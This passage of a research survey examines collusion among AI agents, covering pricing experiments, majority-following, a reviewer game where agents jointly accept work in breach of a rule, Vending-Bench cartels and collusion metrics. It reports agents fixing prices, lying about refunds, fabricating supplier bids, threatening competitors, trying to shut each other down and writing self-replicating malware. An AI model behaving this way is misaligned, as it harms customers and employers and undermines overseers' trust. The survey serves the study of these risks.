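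*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price for two sellers is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Most of the sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The instructions gave patient agents a δ of 0.95 and impatient agents a δ of 0. The researchers ran each market ten times and stopped a run once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

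| Sellers | What differs | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models | Nothing | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient language models | Nothing | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | Goal | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | Information | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | Process | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | Process | 1.58 | 8% |
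| Larger and smaller language model | Process (size only) | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient language models | Nothing | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient language models | Nothing | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient language models | Nothing | 1.51 | 3% |

Prices never settled in the markets with a Q-learner or five sellers. For these markets, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final round, which makes them look more competitive than an average would.

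The figures for three, four and five sellers are also too low, because the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. It is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The agents' prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above these levels. Three agents reached 2.00, the monopoly price for their market. Going from three sellers to five still lowered prices considerably, but they stayed further above the competitive level than the table shows.

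Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one cut the price rise by more than half. The remaining rise may not have depended on any threat. A patient seller can profit from charging more than the competitive price of 1.47 even if its rival considers only current profit, because the rival then does best by raising its own price too. In this market, the patient seller does best by charging about 1.64, to which the rival's best reply is about 1.55. The patient seller then earns 23.7 per 100 potential customers, compared with 22.3 under competition. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged an average of 1.65, close to the calculated 1.64, and the impatient agent charged 1.60.

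When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the other settled at 1.60 and did not follow the informed agent's early attempts to charge more. The informed agent eventually settled at 1.55. At these prices, the informed agent earns about 28 and the other about 25, while two agents charging 1.80 would earn nearly 33 each. The informed agent earned less than it would have if both had been able to see each other's prices.

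Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five runs each. Two patient agents raised prices by 57 per cent, a patient and an impatient agent by 36 per cent, and agents with unequal information by 42 per cent. Differences between agents again lowered prices, but they probably raised profits. The two patient agents coordinated on an average price of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that much, nearly two-thirds of potential customers buy nothing and each seller earns only about 24, not much more than under competition. At the other two average prices, 2.00 and 2.09, each would earn about 33 and 32, close to the monopoly profit.

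### Different decision processes

The Q-learners in these experiments first trained against each other until their strategies settled. Each then faced a language model for up to 1,000 rounds. The language model often wrote that it was keeping its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing different algorithms disrupts collusion because a Q-learner cannot interpret such signals.

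An unfamiliar partner could have had the same effect even if the algorithms were the same. When Arslan and colleagues swapped partners among trained agents of the same kind, profits also fell. Calvano and colleagues' programs could need tens of thousands of rounds to recover from a change of rival, far more than the 1,000 rounds in this experiment. Isolating the effect of the algorithm would also require pairing each trained Q-learner with a Q-learner it had not met.

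A difference in size alone hardly changed the price. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but ended at almost the same price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model changed its price less often and the smaller one gradually moved its price closer, so they call the larger model the leader. The leader later cut its price to about 1.75 while the smaller model stayed near 1.80, which gave the leader more of the profit. However, both models are versions of DeepSeek-R1, so they probably differ less than models from separate providers.

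*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. In each run, four firms with the same costs, instructions and information competed for 200 rounds, and each mixture of models had 20 runs. When all four firms used the same model, the average Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's average was negative because prices in most of its runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed fiercely.

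The table compares each mixed market with the average for the same models in unmixed markets.

| Models in the market | Δ when mixed | Average Δ when unmixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

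Across all the runs, Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of mixing seems to depend on which models are involved. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and both largely stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. Markets with two Gemini firms therefore tended to settle at higher prices. Prices stabilized in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

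The evidence for any single mixture is weak. In the main statistical test, none of the seven differences remained significant after a correction for testing several mixtures at once, although the fall in the market with all four models remained significant in a secondary test.

Retaliation seems to have played little part once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the round after a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time. In the market they shared with DeepSeek, Gemini kept the price high, charging 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek followed just below at 1.79. Gemini earned less, with a Δ of 0.59 compared with DeepSeek's 0.87.

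### People among the algorithms

A person setting prices by hand may differ from a pricing agent more than two language models differ from each other. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) mathematically analyses markets where people and AI agents both set prices. In its model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The AI agents use strategies that none of them could profitably abandon, and which can keep the price at 1.

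One seller then replaces its agent with a person. The model assumes that the person follows a no-regret rule, which over time earns on average about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals, or more. If the replaced agent's profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most about

(1 + ln N)/N

This limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.52 for five and 0.33 for ten.

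The limit follows from how much a typical seller can earn. The sellers share a total profit of at most 1 per round, so in a large market a typical seller earns little. Because the original strategies are stable, it cannot earn much more by switching to a no-regret rule. A no-regret seller captures a substantial share of the market's profit however many rivals it has, so its profit can stay small only if the price is low after the switch.

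If AI agents know who has switched and can adapt their strategies, the proof no longer applies, and the price can stay high in a market of any size. Agents that can tell when a counterpart is human might therefore avoid the fall in price. Laboratory experiments suggest that the mix of people and algorithms affects prices. Collina and colleagues cite work by Normann and Sternberg (2022) and Werner (2024) in which greater use of AI agents led to higher prices, and a study by Schauer and Schnurr (2023) in which mixed markets could have lower prices than all-human ones.

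*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence from German petrol stations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins rose in local markets with two firms after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination may require similar algorithms. But the study compared markets where both firms used software with markets where only one did, so it does not show that both need the same program. High margins may only require each firm to respond quickly to the other, which two different programs could also do.

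### Following the majority

In all these markets, agents can gain from a high price. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; a version appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate when they had nothing to gain. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and the ten models tested came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

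The agents chose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z", with half the group starting on each. The program picked one agent at a time at random, showed it all the other agents' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, earned nothing for agreeing and weren't told to agree. The prompt called the others "friends", but changing this to "people" made little difference to the most capable models.

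For nearly all the models, one formula described how often an agent chose k:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is k's lead over z in number of supporters, divided by the size of the group. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority. The tanh function turns the product βm into a number between −1 and 1.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m = 0.2. An agent picks k 50 per cent of the time if β = 0, 60 per cent if β = 1, and 77 per cent if β = 3. If the lead grows to 40 against 10, the agent with β = 3 picks k 97 per cent of the time. A small early lead can therefore grow until almost all the agents agree, even though neither option is better.

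When β is below 1, early leads fade. Above 1, a lasting majority forms, but full agreement requires a larger β in a larger group. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent with β = 3 picks z about once in 400 choices. A group of 50 such agents usually has no dissenter at any given moment, but a group of 1,000 has two or three. The expected number of dissenters is roughly N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues derive this same threshold for consensus, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

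For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so consensus eventually became practically impossible. According to ScienceAlert, the limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally reached consensus in larger groups. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits may be higher for current ones.

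When the options were meaningful words, "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. In a code review, "approve" and "reject" are probably more like "yes" and "no" than like "k" and "z", so a shared preference could influence the agents more than the current majority does.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) studies groups whose members have such preferences. According to City St George's, a London university, larger groups became more predictable, until they were almost certain to settle on one word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. De Marzo and colleagues, who had deliberately removed any preference between the options, found that larger groups had more difficulty agreeing.

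Majority-following doesn't require lasting partners, punishment or profit, so it should transfer to general-purpose agents more easily than tacit collusion. But it produces a much simpler kind of coordination. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo calls it "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Majority-following could spread a habit of approving changes quickly if agents can see that most reviews in the repository are approvals, but it would not help two agents work out a plan to exchange favours.

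### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to respond in similar ways when their instructions and information are similar, so they may make the same choice without seeing what the others do. In one case, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. Agents can match in this way without any incentive to match or any history with a partner, and doing so can leave all of them worse off.

Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Their overall rewards fell sharply. Anthropic gives no figures and does not compare these agents with a mixed group, so the example shows that copies can fail together but not how often they do.

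In Duffy and Ochs's game, players earn 20 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Suppose each player cooperates half the time. If they choose independently, all four combinations are equally likely and the average payoff is 15. If they are copies that always match, they earn 20 each half the time and 10 each the other half, so the average is still 15. Correlation prevents one copy from exploiting the other, but it raises the chances of joint defection and joint cooperation equally. Whether copies earn more than these independent players depends on how often their model cooperates.

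In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models also differed in when they cooperated. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Two copies of a model with this habit would both defect in the last round, without either reacting to the other.

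The same problem appeared in the all-Gemini markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects*. All four firms opened at 3.00, and in four of 20 runs they stayed there, each earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but any firm could have earned more by charging less.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they sent it automated requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's tactic might have worked if few others had used it. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run Claude models.

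### A market with few model providers

Differences in the agents' positions seem to hinder tacit collusion more dependably than differences in their language models. Unequal patience and information both lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, and both effects have a theoretical explanation. Mixing language models lowered Δ in some markets and raised it in others. The four companies' agents have different goals and often know different things, so a pattern that relies on retaliation should be harder to sustain in the repository than between two identical pricing agents.

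A shared decision process matters more for which findings can carry over to the repository. Agents can come to approve each other's work quickly because they share a habit, without any retaliation, and agents that run on the same model are more likely to share habits. Different instructions would weaken this effect. Neither Keppo and colleagues nor *Who Leads and Who Collects* varied position and process together, so their experiments cannot show how much different instructions would offset the effect of a shared model.

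In a market with few providers, at least two companies are very likely to use the same one. If four companies each choose one of four providers at random, the chance of this is 91 per cent. The chance that all four choose the same provider is only 1.6 per cent, but if one provider has 70 per cent of the market, it would supply all four about 24 per cent of the time.

Knowing which provider made two agents is only a rough guide to how similar they are. Affonso found that provider predicted cooperation better than model size or generation did, and Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. Two companies using different models from the same provider may therefore have agents that behave less alike than agents from competing providers.

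Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms. In the experiments with mixed language models, however, adding a second provider's model sometimes coincided with higher profits, which is a reason for caution. Variety would probably do more to prevent correlated mistakes than to prevent collusion, since a fault in one model would affect fewer agents at once.

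When many agents depend on one provider, they can also change together. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 per cent. If several of the repository's agents switched between two such models on the same day, they could all become stricter or more lenient towards each other. In the repository's records, this could look like retaliation spreading through the group, although no agent had responded to another.

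## What happens when there is no profit figure to maximise?

A pricing agent's success is measured by one number, its profit. General-purpose agents are often given a goal such as "keep the project healthy" and must decide for themselves what counts as success. Such a goal removes much of the incentive that leads pricing agents to set high prices. But it protects against unwanted coordination only as long as agents do not adopt a score of their own that rewards it.

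### What a profit figure does

In the original pricing experiments, each firm earns about 50% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. Agents that see their profit after every round therefore get direct evidence that jointly keeping prices high is more profitable. They don't have to infer what their employers want or judge whether a higher price counts as progress.

The profit figure also leaves out the harm to customers, and nothing else in the agents' feedback reflects it. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per 100 potential customers, but costs those customers about 39.

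The goal "keep the project healthy" need not work in either of these ways. If two agents in the shared repository approve each other's changes without reading them, they save time, but the faults they let through damage a library that all four companies depend on. An agent faithfully pursuing this goal would count that damage as its own failure. Some coordination would also serve the companies. Few employers would object if the agents agreed to add no new features in the week before a release.

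Goals without a profit figure can also set agents against each other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Each agent had a clear goal, but one agent's success ruled out another's, so they had nothing to gain from joint restraint.

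### Two reviewers and an impossible rule

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied unsanctioned coordination in a setting without prices. Pairs of agents worked through ten rounds. In each round, each agent did its own task, such as checking code or searching data, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. A written rule allowed agents to accept work only after receiving its complete log. But each agent could send the other only about 1,000 characters, while the logs averaged 5,289, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The agents could never receive a complete log, so the rule required them to reject the work every time.

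The reward encouraged the opposite behaviour. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the game, explains that the pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, whether or not the log had arrived. In its runs with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, about 87 per cent of the work was correct, so the pair could expect the following points per round.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
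|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **Agent rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

Each agent's instructions were to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule was supposed to take priority. Yet in 93.6 per cent of sequences across ten models, both agents accepted without the log in at least one round. According to Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66 per cent of all rounds and became the norm in 79 per cent of sequences.

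The newspaper describes three routes to joint acceptance, each typical of a different model:

- **Open negotiation.** Agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash explicitly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 per cent of trials.
- **Imitation.** One agent accepted without the log and earned the points, and its partner then relaxed its own standard. This accounted for 62.5 per cent of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna.
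- **Parallel choice.** Both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it, as in 68 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6.

The change took several rounds because it depended on feedback. An agent that followed the rule usually learned afterwards that its partner's work had been correct and its own verdict wrong. It then wrote a private note about what to do next time. Luo and colleagues examined the published records of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and found that 98 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting work switched to accepting it in the next round 63.8 per cent of the time after such a note, and 11.4 per cent after other notes.

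### Is this collusion?

Shi and colleagues use the term "collusion" for joint acceptance without the log, but it differs from tacit collusion because no threat is needed to maintain it. In tacit collusion, a firm that abandons the shared high price gains at once, so something has to deter it. In this game, an agent that goes back to rejecting lowers the pair's score by 7.4 points, whatever its partner does, so accepting is the better choice in every round.

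The agents' behaviour fits this account. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agent rarely accepted in return, but the ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69 per cent of its verdicts, only slightly less often than the 72.5 per cent when its partner was also an ordinary agent.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether agents were protecting each other. Using a shorter version of the game, he took pairs that had already begun to accept jointly, lifted the character limit so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had apparently come to treat a summary as good enough evidence, and stopped once they could check the full logs.

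Joint acceptance still did harm. In Luo and colleagues' runs with the original limit, 10.5 per cent of the ordinary agents' verdicts, or about one in seven of their acceptances, approved faulty work. The share of faulty work overall was close to one in seven, so the summaries the agents exchanged did little to help them tell good work from bad.

The experiment therefore supports the weak reading of the argument from pricing to general-purpose agents. Agents can jointly break a rule in work that resembles code review, without prices and without anyone telling them to. The experiment offers much less support for the strong reading, because it kept most of what distinguishes a pricing game from the repository: a points total after every round, the same partner throughout, two possible verdicts, and a partner running the same model.

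For the repository, however, the result may be more worrying than a high price, because agents could come to approve each other's work quickly in the same way, even without a rule that is impossible to follow. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could send the complete log. Ordinary agents still accepted without it in 35 per cent of verdicts, even by a lenient test of whether the log had arrived.

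### Changing the reward

According to Rzeczpospolita, joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, whether or not the work was correct. Agents that simply wanted points should have accepted more. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so by the higher aim of judging the work correctly. If that is right, they treated the original reward partly as evidence of what the employer really wanted. The result comes from a single model, so it may not apply to others.

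Cahyono ran 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, for ten rounds with no reward points, and no pair ever accepted jointly. This is good evidence that the reward started the behaviour. But the reward normally came with a review explaining why the agents had or had not earned it, so these pairs may also have lacked the information from which others learned to relax the rule.

Once the behaviour started, it often continued without the reward. Cahyono took pairs that had jointly accepted twice and told them points were no longer available.

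| Rounds with joint acceptance | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents know the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono chose only pairs that had formed the habit within ten rounds. Still, they suggest that an agent without a score can keep habits from an earlier job that had one. An agent that kept its old notes when it moved to the repository might bring a relaxed standard of review with it.

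Penalties did not reliably end this behaviour either. When agents lost 10 points for accepting without the log, but were not told why, joint acceptance stayed at 66, 100 and 98 per cent. Adding a message that named the violation reduced it to 19 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 per cent for DeepSeek and 86 per cent for Gemini.

Luo and colleagues kept the game's points and feedback the same but retrained the model with a different reward. During training, an agent gained 1 for a correct verdict based on the complete log, lost 1 for accepting without the log, and gained nothing for rejecting without it. Joint acceptance then fell from 65 per cent of rounds to 1 per cent, while the share of their own tasks that the agents solved barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent. The agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, but they seldom became more lenient in response.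 An agent's response to a score therefore depends on its training as well as on the score.

### Cartels among vending machines

Training may also explain some of the behaviour seen in Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs. The agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock, negotiate with suppliers and set prices, and they can email their competitors. They have far more freedom than agents in a pricing experiment, but their goal is just as clear. *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes instructions that put agents in direct competition on profit and threaten poor performers with shutdown.

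Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed cartels under these conditions, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the same of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs also saw these models lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anderson writes that Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' tests showed no sign of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also made a strategy of reward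 and punishment explicit, frequently threatening price wars against competitors that did not keep to the agreed prices.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 also reports that it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A model without training against hostile agents might well be more trusting, so these results fit Anthropic's explanation. But they also make the fall in price-fixing harder to interpret, because a less capable trader may miss profitable opportunities to collude.

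Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Unless Anthropic had restored the same training, something else can also produce this behaviour.

The contest also rewards earning more than competitors, whereas a pricing experiment measures profit gain. If only the most profitable agents survive, a price floor that raises everyone's profit equally helps nobody win. An agent does best when its competitors respect the floor and it undercuts them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.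 Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers along the way.

Vending-Bench Arena shows that agents with many possible actions can still fix prices when given a profit goal, but it provides little evidence about agents without such a goal.

### Instructions tuned for profit

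Companies can also make an agent pursue a score more strongly by letting software rewrite the agent's instructions until the results improve. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two GPT-5.2 agents that set prices for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. Another language model then read the records and revised the strategic advice given to both agents. It did this three times and could offer only general lessons, not specific prices.

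The agents charged more than the competitive price even without the advice. With it, their prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, including in markets not used in the revisions. Total profit did not change significantly, so the improvement was mainly in how evenly and reliably the agents shared the gains. The statistical evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.03 comparing the original and final instructions).

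The advice to agents was to consider their price relative to the competitor's, avoid exact ties, and follow gradual price rises while keeping a stable gap. It never mentioned an agreement, and each piece could seem like ordinary business sense. But when both firms follow it, their prices can rise together.

The design helped to produce this result. Both agents received the same advice, and the model that revised it was meant to raise their combined profit, which is what a single owner of both firms would want. Real competitors would normally tune their instructions separately, each for its own profit. Tian's experiment shows what can happen if competitors share an optimiser, for instance because they buy the same service, but not what would happen if each used its own.

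The method matters for general-purpose agents because a company can give an agent a vague goal and still tune its instructions against a precise measure. Suppose one of the four companies tells its agent to keep the project healthy, but each month keeps whichever version of the instructions got the most changes merged. The agent never sees a target for merged changes, but its instructions would come to encourage whatever gets changes merged, which might include approving other agents' work quickly in the hope that they do the same.

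### Goals without a score

Vague goals may discourage collusion because, without a common measure, agents cannot easily tell that a joint pattern of behaviour benefits them, and they may disagree about what to aim for. Cahyono's unrewarded pairs followed the rule throughout. An agent whose goal includes the quality of the whole project also has less reason to exploit the people who depend on it.

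This protection fails if the agent replaces the vague goal with a simple one of its own. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found a similar tendency in a pricing market. An agent told to minimise prices lowered them but kept a healthy profit margin that was not in its instructions. It kept its profit above zero even when told to minimise profit, and it sold less when told to maximise demand than when told to minimise profit. It seems to have treated making money as a goal, whatever its instructions were.

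This assumption is natural in pricing, because almost everything written about running a business treats losses as failure. Code review has no single measure comparable to profit, but a repository contains many numbers that an agent could use to judge the project's health, such as the share of tests that pass or the number of changes waiting for review. An agent that tracked the number of waiting changes would see quick approval as progress, while one that tracked failures after each release would see it as a danger. General-purpose agents may also pursue a score that has little to do with what their employers want. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents were pursuing an evaluation score.

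How much weight an agent gives to rare failures can matter more than whether its goal is vague. Luo and colleagues analyse a reviewer that has no evidence about the work in front of it. It gains 1 for approving good work or rejecting bad work, loses 1 for rejecting good work, and loses C for approving bad work. If a share p of the work is good, their result implies that approving everything pays better whenever

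C < (3p − 1)/(1 − p)

When 87 per cent of the work is good, the penalty for approving a faulty change must be about 12 times the reward for approving a good one before rejection becomes the better choice. The penalty must be 37 times the reward when 95 per cent is good, and 197 times when 99 per cent is. An agent therefore has more incentive to stop checking its colleagues' work as they become more reliable. A reviewer in the repository can at least read the code, but reading takes time and is also less useful when faults are rarer.

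The company that mainly wants nothing to break might set C that high, but the company that wants its security fix out by Friday probably would not. Neither company's instruction contains a number, so each agent has to choose one itself.

If the agents choose different measures, they will often disagree about which changes to approve and will find it hard to sustain a joint pattern. But if all four judged the project's health by how short the waiting list was, as copies of one model might, each would treat quick approval as success, much as a pricing agent treats a high price.

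## How can coordination be recognised without a competitive price to compare it with?

If changes to the shared repository start being accepted within minutes, the four companies' agents may have stopped reading each other's work, or they may have become good at writing small, clean changes. In a pricing experiment, economists can settle this kind of question with the profit gain Δ, because they can calculate both the competitive and the monopoly profit from the demand formula. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figures for a repository. Researchers who study more open tasks have instead compared a group with the best result it could have achieved, with the same agents working apart, or with what can be learned from each member's behaviour alone.

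### What the pricing benchmarks provide

A price of 1.80 needs explaining only because firms that set prices independently would charge about 1.47. Keppo and colleagues also used the competitive and monopoly prices to check that their language models were competent. In one-round tests, the models' prices came within 5 per cent of both, so their high prices in repeated play were probably not simple mistakes.

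Suppose the repository's agents approve 80 per cent of changes within an hour. That would need little explanation if careful reviewers working independently would approve 75 per cent that quickly, but a lot if they would approve only 40 per cent, and there is no formula for working out which figure is right. The upper end of the scale is also unclear. Approving every change immediately would save the agents the most time, but it would not serve them best if their employers' payment systems then failed.

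### Regret

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with a known best result. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, which lists the agents, the decisions each one controls, the options for each decision, and rules whose scores add up to a team total. If there are few enough options, a computer can score every combination to find the best possible total. The team's regret is that total minus the one it actually achieved.

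For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each have an assistant that chooses Monday or Tuesday for a meeting. Each person gets 2 points for every colleague who comes on the same day. Ana and Ben each get 3 extra points for coming on Monday, and Cara gets 7 extra points for coming on Tuesday.

| Choices | Ana | Ben | Cara | Team total | Regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
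| Ana and Ben Monday, Cara Tuesday | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| All choose Monday | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 3 |

The best of the eight combinations is for everyone to choose Tuesday, which gives the team a total of 19. Ana's assistant would lose a point by switching to Monday alone, and so would Ben's. If they switch together, each gains a point, Cara loses 4 and the team loses 2. The worst total is 4, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the regret is 2/(19 − 4), or about 0.13.

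Coalition advantage, another of Nakamura and colleagues' measures, shows whether a suspected group did better than the rest. For each agent, it calculates how much more that agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. It then subtracts the suspected group's average from the average for everyone else. When Cara stays on Tuesday, the result is 0, because she could not have done better given what the others chose. If the other two persuade her assistant to choose Monday, the result is 3, because Tuesday would have earned her 7 instead of 4. The measure therefore detects when agents are steered into bad choices, but not when they are harmed by others' choices.

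Measuring regret avoids counting useful teamwork as collusion, since teamwork raises the team's total. But it cannot distinguish collusion from error. If Ana's and Ben's assistants had both misread a calendar and chosen Monday, the regret would still be 2. Nakamura and colleagues partly address this by comparing each result with a control run, in which the agents do the same task under normal conditions.

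Regret also misses coordination that shifts rewards from some members of the team to others. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some groups of agents to maximise their own reward. Groups that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually gained an advantage, yet the team's regret stayed about the same as without collusion. Regret also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the scoring rules include it. For example, two firms charging the monopoly price would have zero regret if the score were their joint profit.

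### Talk without action

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen members of a cooperative team a private channel, without suggesting a use for it, and compared the results with the same team's results without the channel. They tested 19 models. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

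With the private channel, the collusion score rose by 0.51 on average (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change could easily be due to chance. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't choose the actions that would carry out the plan.

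GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. It had shown a large advantage in the main test, so the researchers reran it with 50 random starting points instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they had picked the model for its earlier score.

The gap between talk and action could arise because agents fail to carry out their plans. In another test, agents running Kimi K2 were told to collude but did hardly better, even when they could choose before everyone else and better options were available. The judge may also have counted ordinary teamwork as collusion. In one private message, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to "avoid duplicates". The judge agreed with a panel of human raters about as well as one human did, but people may also find it hard to tell collusion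 from a sensible division of labour. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of privacy from that of extra communication.

These measures would be hard to use in the repository. Someone would have to score every possible combination of code and reviews, and decide beforehand which agents to suspect. Colosseum's tasks also involve a single round of decisions, whereas the harm from approving a faulty change may not appear for months.

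### The same agents working apart

When the best result is unknown, researchers can still compare the same agents with and without interaction. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses a definition of collusion based on such a comparison. The definition depends on how access to a secret tool changes what the colluders and their victims earn, not on what the agents intended.

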